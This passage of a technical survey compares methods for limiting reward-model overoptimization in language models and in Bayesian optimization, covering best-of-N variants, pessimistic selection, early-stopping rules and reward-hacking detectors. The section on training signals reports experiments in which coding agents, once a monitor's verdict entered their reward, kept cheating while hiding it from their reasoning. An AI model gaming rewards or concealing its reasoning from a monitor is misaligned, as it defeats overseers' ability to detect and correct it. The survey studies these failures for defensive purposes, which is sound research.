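For N above a multiple of R/β times a logarithm, the regret bound matches the chi-squared penalty's up to constant factors. The bound does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot push regret above it, though regret can still rise with N if it starts below the bound. The best β is again √(ε/C), which gives regret of the optimal order, √(Cε). In the example, β is about 0.003 and the algorithm needs about 3,300 draws, ignoring constants, roughly twelve times as many as best-of-N. Huang and colleagues also show that any algorithm that only draws and scores responses needs on the order of 1/√ε draws, or 100 here, to reach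 the optimal rate.

The same procedure would need far more draws with a KL penalty, because the ratios can be exponentially large. With β = 0.1 and R = 1, it could need about 22,000 instead of about 10, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 samples per question and chose the β that gave the highest accuracy. The table shows the relative change in accuracy compared with a single response from the language model Mistral-7B. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones. The reward models are listed in order of size, from 1.4 to 8 billion parameters.

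| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ARMO-RM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than a single response, and pessimism prevented the loss. With ARMO-RM, pessimism reduced accuracy somewhat. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem and found that ARMO-RM gave its highest scores only to correct responses, so best-of-N had no top-scoring wrong answers to select. Best-of-N should also be nearly optimal in these tests when N is well chosen, because every answer is either right or wrong. The experiments therefore don't cover the kind of problem where pessimism has a theoretical advantage. A small test on open-ended questions was too noisy to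 show a difference between the two methods.

### Reward or win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N because they measure success by win rate instead of average reward. They argue that the size of the true reward often means little, because annotators only compare responses. Let m be the largest fraction of random pairs that the reward model may misrank.

By the reward model's own ranking, best-of-N beats a random response with probability N/(N + 1). By the same argument as for the quantilizer, the true win rate is at least

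N/(N + 1) − Nm

If the reward model misranks 1% of pairs, the best choice is again N = 9, which guarantees a win rate of 81%. At the same error rate, the rule that draws at random from the top fraction of a large batch gave 86%.

For a general comparison policy c, Sriraman and Block bound the shortfall in win rate by two terms. The first is of order Nm ln(1/m), and the second is the total amount by which c's probabilities exceed M times the reference probabilities, where M = N/ln(1/m). They prove that no algorithm that only draws and scores samples can improve on this bound by more than a logarithmic factor. If c has coverage coefficient C, a well-chosen N gives a shortfall of order √(Cm), up to logarithmic factors, so the cube root disappears.

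Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, unlike the top-fraction rule. The chi-squared rule also avoids this decline, but it can have a much lower win rate. For any factor, Sriraman and Block construct a problem on which the chi-squared rule's shortfall exceeds the top-fraction rule's by that factor, even with the best β. The chi-squared weights depend on the sizes of the scores, but a limit on misranked pairs constrains only their order.

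These results don't contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because a high win rate and a high average reward can require different policies. Suppose nearly all reference responses are worth 0.5. A rule that always returns a response worth 0.51 has a win rate of almost 100% and an average reward of 0.51. A rule that returns a response worth 1 80% of the time, and one worth 0 otherwise, has a win rate of 80% and an average reward of 0.8. According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier lower bounds depend on rare responses with high rewards, which barely affect the win rate.

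The assumptions about error also differ. Under a limit on misranked pairs, the worst case grows with the largest ratio. Any rule that competes with c has to allow large ratios if c does, so best-of-N is at no great disadvantage. Under a limit on mean squared error, the worst case grows with the coverage coefficient, which can stay small when a few responses have very large ratios if most ratios are small. InferenceTimePessimism can keep the coefficient small in this way. In the example with β = 0.003, it allows ratios of about 300. Best-of-N needs at least 300 draws to allow the same ratios. Its coverage coefficient is about N/2 for continuous scores, so with 300 draws it is about 150.

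A developer who only wants users to prefer the new responses can therefore use best-of-N with a moderate N. If some failures are much worse than others, the cube-root result applies instead.

### Finding the best N from labelled responses

The best N in these bounds depends on quantities that the developer rarely knows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proposes estimating the best N directly from responses that have both a proxy score and a true reward. Its method, *HedgeTune*, needs this data only once and doesn't need the language model's probabilities. The true rewards can come from a stronger model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every request.

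HedgeTune first converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 among the reference policy's responses. The highest of N independent percentiles has probability density N u^(N−1). If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-N has an average true reward of

∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

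∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and rounds N to a whole number. The factor 1 + N ln u is positive near the top of the ranking and negative further down. At the solution, the true reward gained by returning top-ranked responses more often equals the true reward lost by returning the others less often.

For example, let r(u) = u − u^100. True reward follows the percentile closely up to about 0.95, but drops to 0.62 at the 99th percentile and to zero at the top. The average true reward is N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 100), which peaks at 0.82 when N is 10. At N = 100 it is 0.49, the same as for a single response.

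The equation can have more than one solution. Khalaf and colleagues claim that for any bounded true reward, the average has at most one peak or trough as N grows. For best-of-N, this holds if r(u) rises and then falls, but not in general. If r(u) = u − u^10 + u^1000, the average rises to 0.52 at N = 3, falls to 0.17 near N = 90 and reaches 0.91 at N = 10,000. Using the labels to plot the whole curve is safer than relying on a single solution.

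Estimates for large N also effectively rest on few labels. The coverage coefficient is about N/2, so 1,000 labelled responses provide about as much information about best-of-100 as 20 responses chosen by best-of-100.

HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-N*, which returns one of the N responses, chosen with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ gives a nearly random choice from the batch, and a large one gives ordinary best-of-N. At the best λ, true reward and percentile are uncorrelated among the returned responses. Aminian and colleagues find that this kind of smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

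In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between proxy score and true reward at the top of the ranking. When they reversed it for only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 samples onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model, which stood in for the true objective. Where true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. For proxies that conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

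### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose *caution*, a rule that penalizes unusual responses instead of limiting N and needs no true rewards. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the language model. The prediction error tends to be small on similar responses and larger on unusual ones. Caution subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward model's score and returns the response with the highest result.

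Caution has the form of a lower confidence bound, but its margin does not bound the reward model's error. It does not protect against errors on familiar-looking responses, and it can reject a good response just for being unusual. Yu and colleagues prove that it improves on best-of-N, but their proof covers only a simplified linear setting with strong assumptions.

They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K problems and also tested it on two harder sets of questions, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was OASST. Each cell gives the highest accuracy for any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

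| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the harder questions, the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and return the most familiar response. The penalty still helped there, although the predictor was trained only on GSM8K responses.

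Part of the benefit seems to come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, incorrect, and not in the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another example, the penalty moved a short, correct response in the right format from 976th place to first.

The strength of the penalty mattered only moderately. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 80% to 81% when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight, but only 72.5% when it had 20%. The choice of features mattered more. When the network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%. A network that predicted features more accurately wasn't better, perhaps because it also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

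Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it restrains all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Caution can treat two equally rare responses differently, but it lacks InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee, which holds for any pattern of errors with a given mean square.

### Adapting to the spread of the scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the selection rule to each prompt. They argue that cautious selection wastes most of the search when high scores are rare, because it seldom returns the few best responses. They also argue that stronger selection gains little and mainly adds risk when many responses already score near the maximum.

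Their rule rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and looks at the K highest of the N scores, where K is about √N. It averages

ln((1 − s′)/(1 − s))

over these K scores s, where s′ is the next score below them. The result, κ, is an estimate of how densely responses crowd near the maximum. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 1. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, but this differs from the usual meaning, since their scores are bounded.

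The rule then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts, and returns one of the N responses with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1)s/λ)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight e^(s/λ) of soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it is linear in the score. With λ = 0.1 and α close to 1, a response that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be returned as one that scores 0.5. That ratio falls to 2.9 at α = 1.5 and 1.8 at α = 2.

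The linear weights have no cutoff, so they cannot favor high-scoring samples nearly as strongly as InferenceTimePessimism can. With evenly spread scores, they cannot raise the average proxy score above 0.67, however small λ is, whereas InferenceTimePessimism reached 0.93 in the earlier example.

Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive rule with up to 1,024 samples on math questions, multiple-choice questions, and open-ended instructions, using a second reward model as the true objective for the instructions. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often declined at large N, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive rule generally avoided both problems, but its advantage depended on the models. It beat all the alternatives on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM, but only matched best-of-N on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM.

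The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, and the developer still has to choose λ, κ₀ and K. A more basic weakness is that κ depends only on how the proxy scores are spread, not on whether they are accurate. If the reward model badly overrates one response and scores all the others low, κ can be small. The rule then moves towards exponential weights, which favour the overrated response most.

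## Stopping training early

Best-of-N limits optimization pressure through the number of responses it compares. When a developer instead trains a policy against the proxy, pressure builds during the run, and the most direct way to limit it is to stop training. It is hard to know when to stop because the proxy score keeps rising after the true reward has started to fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping point from a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Other methods rely on signs of overoptimization and offer no worst-case bound.

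### Policies as points and rewards as directions

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Its total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. We can therefore treat the list of frequencies as a point and the reward function as a direction. A policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

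The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid whose corners are deterministic policies. With S states and A actions, it has S × (A − 1) dimensions. Only the part of a reward function that lies along these dimensions affects how policies rank, so Karwowski and colleagues project both rewards onto them and measure the angle between the projections. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

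Suppose a clinic sees two equally common kinds of patient. It gives a drug to a share x of the first kind and a share y of the second, so the polytope is a square. (Distances in the square are proportional to distances between visit frequencies.) The proxy reward is 4x + y, and training starts from a random policy that treats half of each group. The path of steepest ascent first raises x four times as fast as y. When x reaches 1, the path hits the edge of the square, and only y can still rise. The table shows what happens under two possible true rewards:

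| Policy | x, y | Proxy: 4x + y | True reward if 4x − 2y | True reward if 4x + 2y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Edge of the square | 1, 0.625 | 4.625 | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| End of training | 1, 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

If the drug harms the second kind of patient, true reward rises until the path reaches the edge, because the large benefit to the first group outweighs the harm. True reward then falls, because the first group has nothing left to gain and the proxy is wrong about the second group.

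The same thing happens in larger problems. If the starting policy is inside the polytope and the angle between the rewards is below 90°, true reward rises at first. The path turns each time it meets a new face, and it never turns back towards the proxy's direction. True reward therefore becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

### The stopping rule

Let φ be the angle between a training step and the direction of the projected proxy. The proxy gain per unit of distance is then the size of the projected proxy times cos φ. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, it can be up to φ + θ away from the step. It can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

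(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the projected proxy)

The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the formula in its Corollary 1.

In the example, the proxy has size √(4² + 1²) = 4.12, so with θ = 45° the threshold is 2.92. The proxy rises by 4.12 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 1 on the second, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops at the edge. Stopping there avoids a loss of 0.75 if the true reward is 4x − 2y, which lies 41° from the proxy. If the true reward is 4x + 2y, only 13° from the proxy, stopping forgoes a gain of 0.75.

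The resulting policy is at least as good as every earlier policy on the path, for every true reward within the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues also state that it has the best worst case of any policy on the path, provided that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases. That claim is true in the square, but not always in higher dimensions. With three equally common kinds of patient, a proxy of 4x + 3y + 2z and θ = 25°, the rule stops before the last stretch. Completing that stretch would raise the smallest possible gain over the starting policy from 3.52 to 3.56, if the true reward is as large as the proxy. The gain would shrink for some true rewards, but not for those where it was smallest before that stretch.

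### What the rule costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and systems of up to 512 states with random transitions. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. The falls were larger when the angle was larger, but the number of states made no significant difference.

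The rule prevented every fall, but it usually stopped too early. The table gives the true reward lost by stopping, for one of the two optimization methods they used (the other gave similar results):

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

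These averages include the roughly 80% of cases with no fall to prevent, but the rule often reduced reward even when there was a fall. In a line fitted to the cases with a fall, the average loss from stopping is 39% for the smallest falls and reaches zero only when the fall is about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

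The angle rule is similarly cautious in the running example of 1,000 options. Suppose the proxy overrates the top option by 10 and scores all the others correctly. The angle between the two rewards is then 49°, although only one score is wrong. Steepest ascent from a random draw follows the policies that a chi-squared penalty produces as β falls, gradually dropping the lowest-scoring options, so the angle rule here amounts to a way of choosing β. With θ = 49°, it stops when about 830 options remain, at a true value of 0.70. The best point on the path has about 245 options left and a true value of 0.84, while training to the end gives a true value of −9.

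### Choosing the angle and computing the distance

If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection. In the clinic example, setting θ = 10° gives a threshold of 0.72. The second stretch gains 1 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so training runs to the end as it would without the rule. If θ is too large, the only harm is that training stops too early.

A safe value of θ is hard to justify from ordinary data. The angle does not give more weight to states and actions that the reference policy visits often, so a large error on an action the policy never takes widens the angle as much as the same error on a common one. A reward model that is accurate on typical responses could still be at a wide angle to the true reward if it scores gibberish inaccurately.

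Computing the distance moved is a separate obstacle. In a small problem, the designer can find the visit frequencies by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown for each state-action pair. A 14 by 14 grid with five actions has 980 unknowns. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses, which is too many for this method.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from sampled behaviour, but warn that this may be slow and noisy. For long texts, this estimate does not work at all. If a developer draws 1,000 responses from each of two policies and no response occurs twice, the estimated distance between the policies is √(2,000 × 0.001²) = 0.045, whether the policies are identical or completely different.

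The rule may be more useful as a signal to collect further information. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that pauses training when the rule triggers, uses the true objective to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and then resumes training. They prove that the procedure ends at the optimal policy for the true objective if repeated improvements reduce θ to zero. In the clinic example, training pauses when the only open question is whether the drug helps the second kind of patient, which a small trial might answer.

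### Watching for outliers

Developers of language models can instead monitor the policy's responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with an *information bottleneck*. The network compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256, and training encourages it to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. The detector works as follows:

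1. Compress a sample of responses from the reference policy, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the results.
2. Compress each response from the policy in training to a list s, and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Flag the response if fewer than 1% of reference responses would have such a large d², assuming that they follow a normal distribution.
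4. Track the share of flagged responses during training.

With 128 numbers per response, d² averages 128 for the reference policy, and the cutoff is about 168. The distance resembles the margin for linear features in offline reinforcement learning, which is also large for unusual combinations of features. Miao and colleagues show that subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward is a form of pessimism if the reward is linear in the compressed features. But using the distance as an alarm does not limit the loss of true reward.

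Tests of the idea used four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as reward hacking if it was highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. These responses were consistently outliers in the bottleneck model's internal features, and the share of outliers stayed low early in training before rising sharply. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably match the labels. A developer therefore needs the bottleneck model for monitoring even when training against a different reward model.

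Miao and colleagues also used the detector to stop real training runs of Llama2-7B against an ordinary reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, stopping early substantially improved results on two datasets and did better than a KL penalty with a hand-tuned coefficient. This is direct evidence that a symptom can be a useful stopping signal, but it comes from one language model and uses an AI judge in place of the true objective. The labels also cover only three kinds of failure, so the detector might not flag an answer that is confident, fluent and false.

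### Other signals during training

Wang and colleagues describe *energy loss*, a signal that Miao and several co-authors proposed in an earlier paper. As reward hacking sets in, the total size of the activations in the policy's final layer drops sharply compared with the original model. The proposed explanation is that the policy's outputs have begun to follow a high-scoring template regardless of the prompt. The check needs no extra network and uses activations that the model already computes, so it adds little computation to training. It suits failures in which the output doesn't depend on the prompt, and would be less likely to catch flattery tailored to the user.

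Another method tests the reward model instead of the policy. *Evaluator stress tests* either change the formatting of the policy's responses or damage their content. If the score changes a lot with the formatting but hardly at all with the content, recent gains probably come from exploiting the reward model. The KL divergence is the most common metric to monitor, but a harmful change of style may barely raise it.

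Wang and colleagues warn that any such signal can lose its value once developers optimize against it. They cite experiments in which a monitor read coding agents' reasoning and detected reward hacking well. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the agents learned to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. Using a signal only to halt a run puts much less optimization pressure on it, because the policy receives no reward for avoiding detection. Some pressure remains if a developer tries many training setups and keeps the ones that never trigger a halt.

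### Stopping when evaluations fall

The most direct symptom is a fall in the policy's score on a separate evaluation, such as a benchmark not used in the training reward. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule based on such falls for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared hardware. The rule halts an RLHF run after two consecutive falls in the evaluation score, keeps the checkpoint with the best score, and gives the processors to other jobs.

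Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only in a simulator, with artificial training curves. Each simulation had 200 jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs, which were evaluated after every 15% of training. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then dropped by 0.10 to 0.30. In the other 40%, it rose throughout, apart from noise. The training loss levelled off in both groups. In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped. The last column gives the share of all computing time spent on runs past their peak.

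| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positives | Time past the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | – | 0% | 0% | 34.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 19.5% |
| Stop when the loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| Stop after two falls (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 26.9% |

The false-positive rates seem to include jobs other than RLHF, which these rules rarely or never stop. The second rule halts every healthy RLHF run, so its rate would be 100% if only those runs were counted. On that basis, EvalStop's rate is about 2%.

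The simulation shows that two falls in a row can separate the two kinds of curve, but the researchers built the difference into the curves. They call a replay on records of real training "the primary missing validation". A real run might level off instead of rising steadily or falling clearly. If true quality is constant and the noise is independent, two falls in a row will occur about half the time in six evaluations and about 97% of the time in twenty. Stopping on that basis does little harm unless the run would have improved later.

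Noise makes the rule less accurate even on the artificial curves. When the noise's standard deviation rose from 0.01 to 0.05, precision fell from 100% to 91% and recall from 100% to 89%. At 0.12, comparable to the smaller drops, precision was 81% and recall 70%. Requiring more falls in a row would reduce false alarms, but with so few evaluations, a run is nearly over by the time the rule can stop it. When Zhang and colleagues required four falls in a row, the rule stopped at most two of the 200 jobs, compared with 93 when they required two.

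The rule also stops runs late. If a run peaks at 65% of training, the next two evaluations come at 75% and 90%, so the run cannot stop before 90%. EvalStop saved only 9.9% of the planned computing time in the main test. Evaluating after every 5% of training raised the saving to 24.1%, while evaluating after every 30% reduced it to 0.7%.

A developer who saved every checkpoint could finish the run and still return to the one with the best evaluation score, so stopping early does not itself improve the final model here. The separate evaluation protects quality, but it also becomes a proxy if developers repeatedly use it to select checkpoints.

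### Predicting when the trouble starts

Reward hacking is often easier to detect than to prevent, so a developer might try to predict when it will begin. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack* for language models that learn to write code by reinforcement learning. They found that the onset varied substantially between training setups and between repeated runs of the same setup. The amount of hacking at the start did not determine the onset. Stopping after a number of steps that was safe in one run may therefore be too late in the next.

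Deng and colleagues' simulator uses a handful of smaller real training runs to learn how hacking develops, then predicts a distribution of onset times for a new setup without running it. They used it to compare schedules for the same training tasks and found schedules that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over. A developer could set the length of a run from the early end of the predicted distribution, but this would protect only against hacking that the detector can recognize.

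## Termination rules in Bayesian optimization

In Bayesian optimization, the optimizer keeps measuring as it searches, so it can correct its model and estimate how much further search could gain. Termination rules use such estimates to end the search before the evaluation budget runs out. One reason to stop is that no untested input can be much better than the best one found. Another is that the measurements reflect the true objective too poorly for further search to help.

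Inaccurate measurements are common in hyperparameter tuning, where a developer chooses settings such as the learning rate before training a model. The true objective is a low error on new data, but a query returns only the validation error, measured on a limited set of examples kept out of training. The optimizer therefore depends on two proxies, because the surrogate predicts the validation error, which stands in for the true error. Below, the *target* is whatever the queries measure.

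### A bound on the remaining regret

A Gaussian process treats the target's values at different inputs as jointly normal. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs before any queries, and it is usually larger for inputs that are close together. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the queries so far have returned a list of results y, with noise of variance λ. The predicted mean and variance at an input x are then

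μ(x) = cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ c

where c lists the covariances between x and the queried inputs, and K is the matrix of covariances among the queried inputs.

For example, let the covariance of two inputs at distance d be e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the *length-scale*, and suppose a single noise-free query returns 2. Half a length-scale away, the model predicts 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.47. One length-scale away, it predicts 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Three length-scales away, the prediction is almost back to the prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation depends on where the queries were but not on their results, so a surprising result does not widen it unless the optimizer re-estimates the length-scale and the prior variance.

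Suppose the optimizer wants to minimize the target, and that with high probability every value lies within b standard deviations of its predicted mean. Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, use these intervals to limit the remaining regret:

remaining regret ≤ (lowest upper bound among the queried inputs) − (lowest lower bound anywhere)

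If the lowest upper bound on validation error among queried inputs is 12.5% and the lowest lower bound across all inputs is 11.0%, then the best queried input has an error of at most 12.5% and no input can have an error below 11.0%. Further search can therefore reduce the error by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The bound's reliability depends on b. With nine hyperparameters and 100 queries, the formula that Makarova and colleagues start from gives a b of about 5.3, but they follow common practice and scale it down to about 2.4. They also substitute the number of hyperparameters for the number of candidate inputs in the theorem. Their intervals are therefore practical estimates without a formal guarantee.

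### Stopping when the target is too inaccurate

Let f(x) be the true error of setting x and v(x) its validation error. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the setting with the lowest validation error found so far, o the setting with the lowest true error, and m the lowest validation error of any setting. Then

f(a) − f(o) = [f(a) − v(a)] + [v(a) − m] + [m − v(o)] + [v(o) − f(o)]

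The first and last brackets are at most ε each. The second is the remaining regret on the target, and the third cannot be positive. So

true regret ≤ 2ε + remaining regret

With ε at one percentage point, reducing the remaining regret from 10 points to 1 lowers the bound from 12 points to 3. Eliminating the last point lowers it only to 2. Makarova and colleagues therefore recommend stopping once the remaining regret is about as small as the error in the target.

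This bound never gets worse as the search continues, unlike the guarantees for best-of-N or for a quantilizer with a shrinking q. The difference comes from assuming that the error is at most ε on every setting, which rules out even a few huge overestimates. The rule thus saves computing time that would probably bring little benefit, but the bound does not show that continuing would do harm.

Makarova and colleagues estimate the target's error when it comes from *cross-validation*. The developer splits the data into k equal parts, trains on all but one part, tests on that part, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. The target is the average of the k results. If s² is the sample variance of these results, the variance of their average is approximately

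(1/k + test size/training size) × s²

For tenfold cross-validation, the estimated variance of the mean score is (1/10 + 1/9)s², or about 0.21s², where s is the standard deviation of the ten results. The 1/9 term corrects for the overlap between training sets. Independent results would not need it, and their variance would be 0.1s². The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.46s. The rule stops the search when the bound on remaining regret falls below the standard error of the best setting found. If s is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.92 points. The search in the earlier example would continue, because an improvement of 1.5 points is still possible.

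The standard error is only a rough substitute for ε. If the test examples happen to be easy, every setting looks better than it is but the ranking does not change, so the threshold may be too high. It may also be too low, because the optimizer's curse probably makes the error on the chosen setting larger than a typical one. Makarova and colleagues call the variance formula unbiased, but *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a proof that no unbiased estimator of this variance exists.

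### How well the cross-validation rule works

Makarova and colleagues tuned two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forests, on 19 small datasets. A full run had 200 steps, and their own rule could not stop a run in the first 20. The table gives the average time saved and the relative loss in test error compared with a full run:

| Rule | XGBoost: time saved | XGBoost: loss | Random forest: time saved | Random forest: loss |
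|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 10 steps without improvement | 84% | 5.1% | 84% | 3.1% |
| Stop after 50 steps without improvement | 50% | 2.1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Cross-validation rule, variance 0.21s² | 14% | 0.3% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Cross-validation rule, variance 0.5s² | 22% | 0.6% | 58% | 1.3% |

For random forests, the looser cross-validation rule saved more time than the 50-step rule and lost slightly less accuracy. For XGBoost, it saved much less time but also lost much less accuracy, so which rule is better depends on how the developer values time relative to accuracy. On average, the full run had slightly lower test error than the runs stopped early, so overoptimization was not typical.

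Overoptimization does occur, though. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections, leaving out runs in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the rest showed no overoptimization, but about 10% ended with a setting that did worse on test data than the one they started from. They also applied the cross-validation rule to runs of a Bayesian optimizer with fivefold cross-validation. In runs with some overoptimization, the rule reduced its size by about a quarter. They suggest that the benefit was small partly because fivefold cross-validation had already prevented most of the overoptimization.

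Without cross-validation, the developer can set the threshold directly as a tolerance for regret. Makarova and colleagues tested this on neural networks for four datasets, with 50 runs each. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule stopped all 200 runs, and regret exceeded the tolerance in 41 of them. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it stopped 112 runs, and regret exceeded the tolerance in 12. Regret was therefore within the tolerance in about 80% to 90% of stopped runs. But a tolerance of 0.01 was too loose for two datasets, on which a full run would have roughly halved the test error.

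### Estimating the probability of success

The gap between the bounds can stay wide after the search has effectively finished. Suppose that, in a minimization problem, the best setting has a value between 0.8 and 1.2 and every other setting has a value above 1.5. The gap is 0.4 because it is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the same setting's value, but the regret from choosing that setting is certainly zero.

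Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, avoids this by estimating the probability that the regret is small. The rule stops when, under the model, a candidate is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. To test a candidate, the optimizer does the following:

1. Draw a complete function at random from the Gaussian process, given the data.
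2. Find the optimum of that function, and check whether the candidate's value is within ε of it.
3. Repeat until the share of successful draws is clearly above or below the required level.

The required probability is slightly higher than 1 − δ because random draws can give the wrong answer. With δ = 5%, for example, Wilson requires 97.5% and reserves half of δ for this sampling error. The test starts with 64 draws and adds more until a confidence interval for the probability excludes 97.5%.

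Wilson proves that the search almost surely ends and that the returned point meets the criterion under the model. The proof assumes that the inputs form a unit cube, that the kernel changes smoothly enough, and that the queries would eventually come arbitrarily close to every input if the search continued. Several standard ways of choosing queries satisfy this last condition. The proof doesn't assume that the model is right about the real target, so it gives no guarantee about that target.

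When Wilson drew test functions from a known Gaussian process, Wilson's rule worked as intended. With four-dimensional inputs and fairly noisy queries, it stopped after a median of 86 queries and succeeded in 96% of runs. The best fixed budget, chosen with hindsight, was 94 queries, and the rule based on the gap between bounds ran to the limit of 256. In a nearly noise-free version, Wilson's rule succeeded in 99% of runs with the true kernel settings, but in 88% when the optimizer estimated them from the data. Estimating them lowered the gap rule's success rate from 97% to 66%.

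### Regret bounds for upper-confidence search

Another criterion relies on how the optimizer chooses its queries. GP-UCB maximizes a target by always querying the input with the highest upper bound, μ + bσ. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization*, give the standard regret bound for this method. If all the bounds hold, the value at the optimum is at most its upper bound, which is no higher than the upper bound at the queried input. The value at the queried input is at least its lower bound, μ − bσ. The regret of each query is therefore at most the width of its interval, 2bσ.

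Adding these widths over T queries gives

total regret ≤ √(8 T b² γ / ln(1 + 1/λ))

when the kernel's prior variance is at most 1. Here γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that T noisy queries could reveal about the target. If γ grows slowly enough, the average regret per query approaches zero, so some queries must get close to the optimum.

How fast this happens depends on the kernel and the number of input dimensions d. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) reports that γ grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1) for the smooth kernel in the earlier example, and no faster than T^(d/(2ν+d)), apart from logarithmic factors, for the rougher Matérn kernel with smoothness ν. With the common choice ν = 2.5, halving the bound on average regret takes about 7 times as many queries in two dimensions and 21 times as many in six, again ignoring logarithms.

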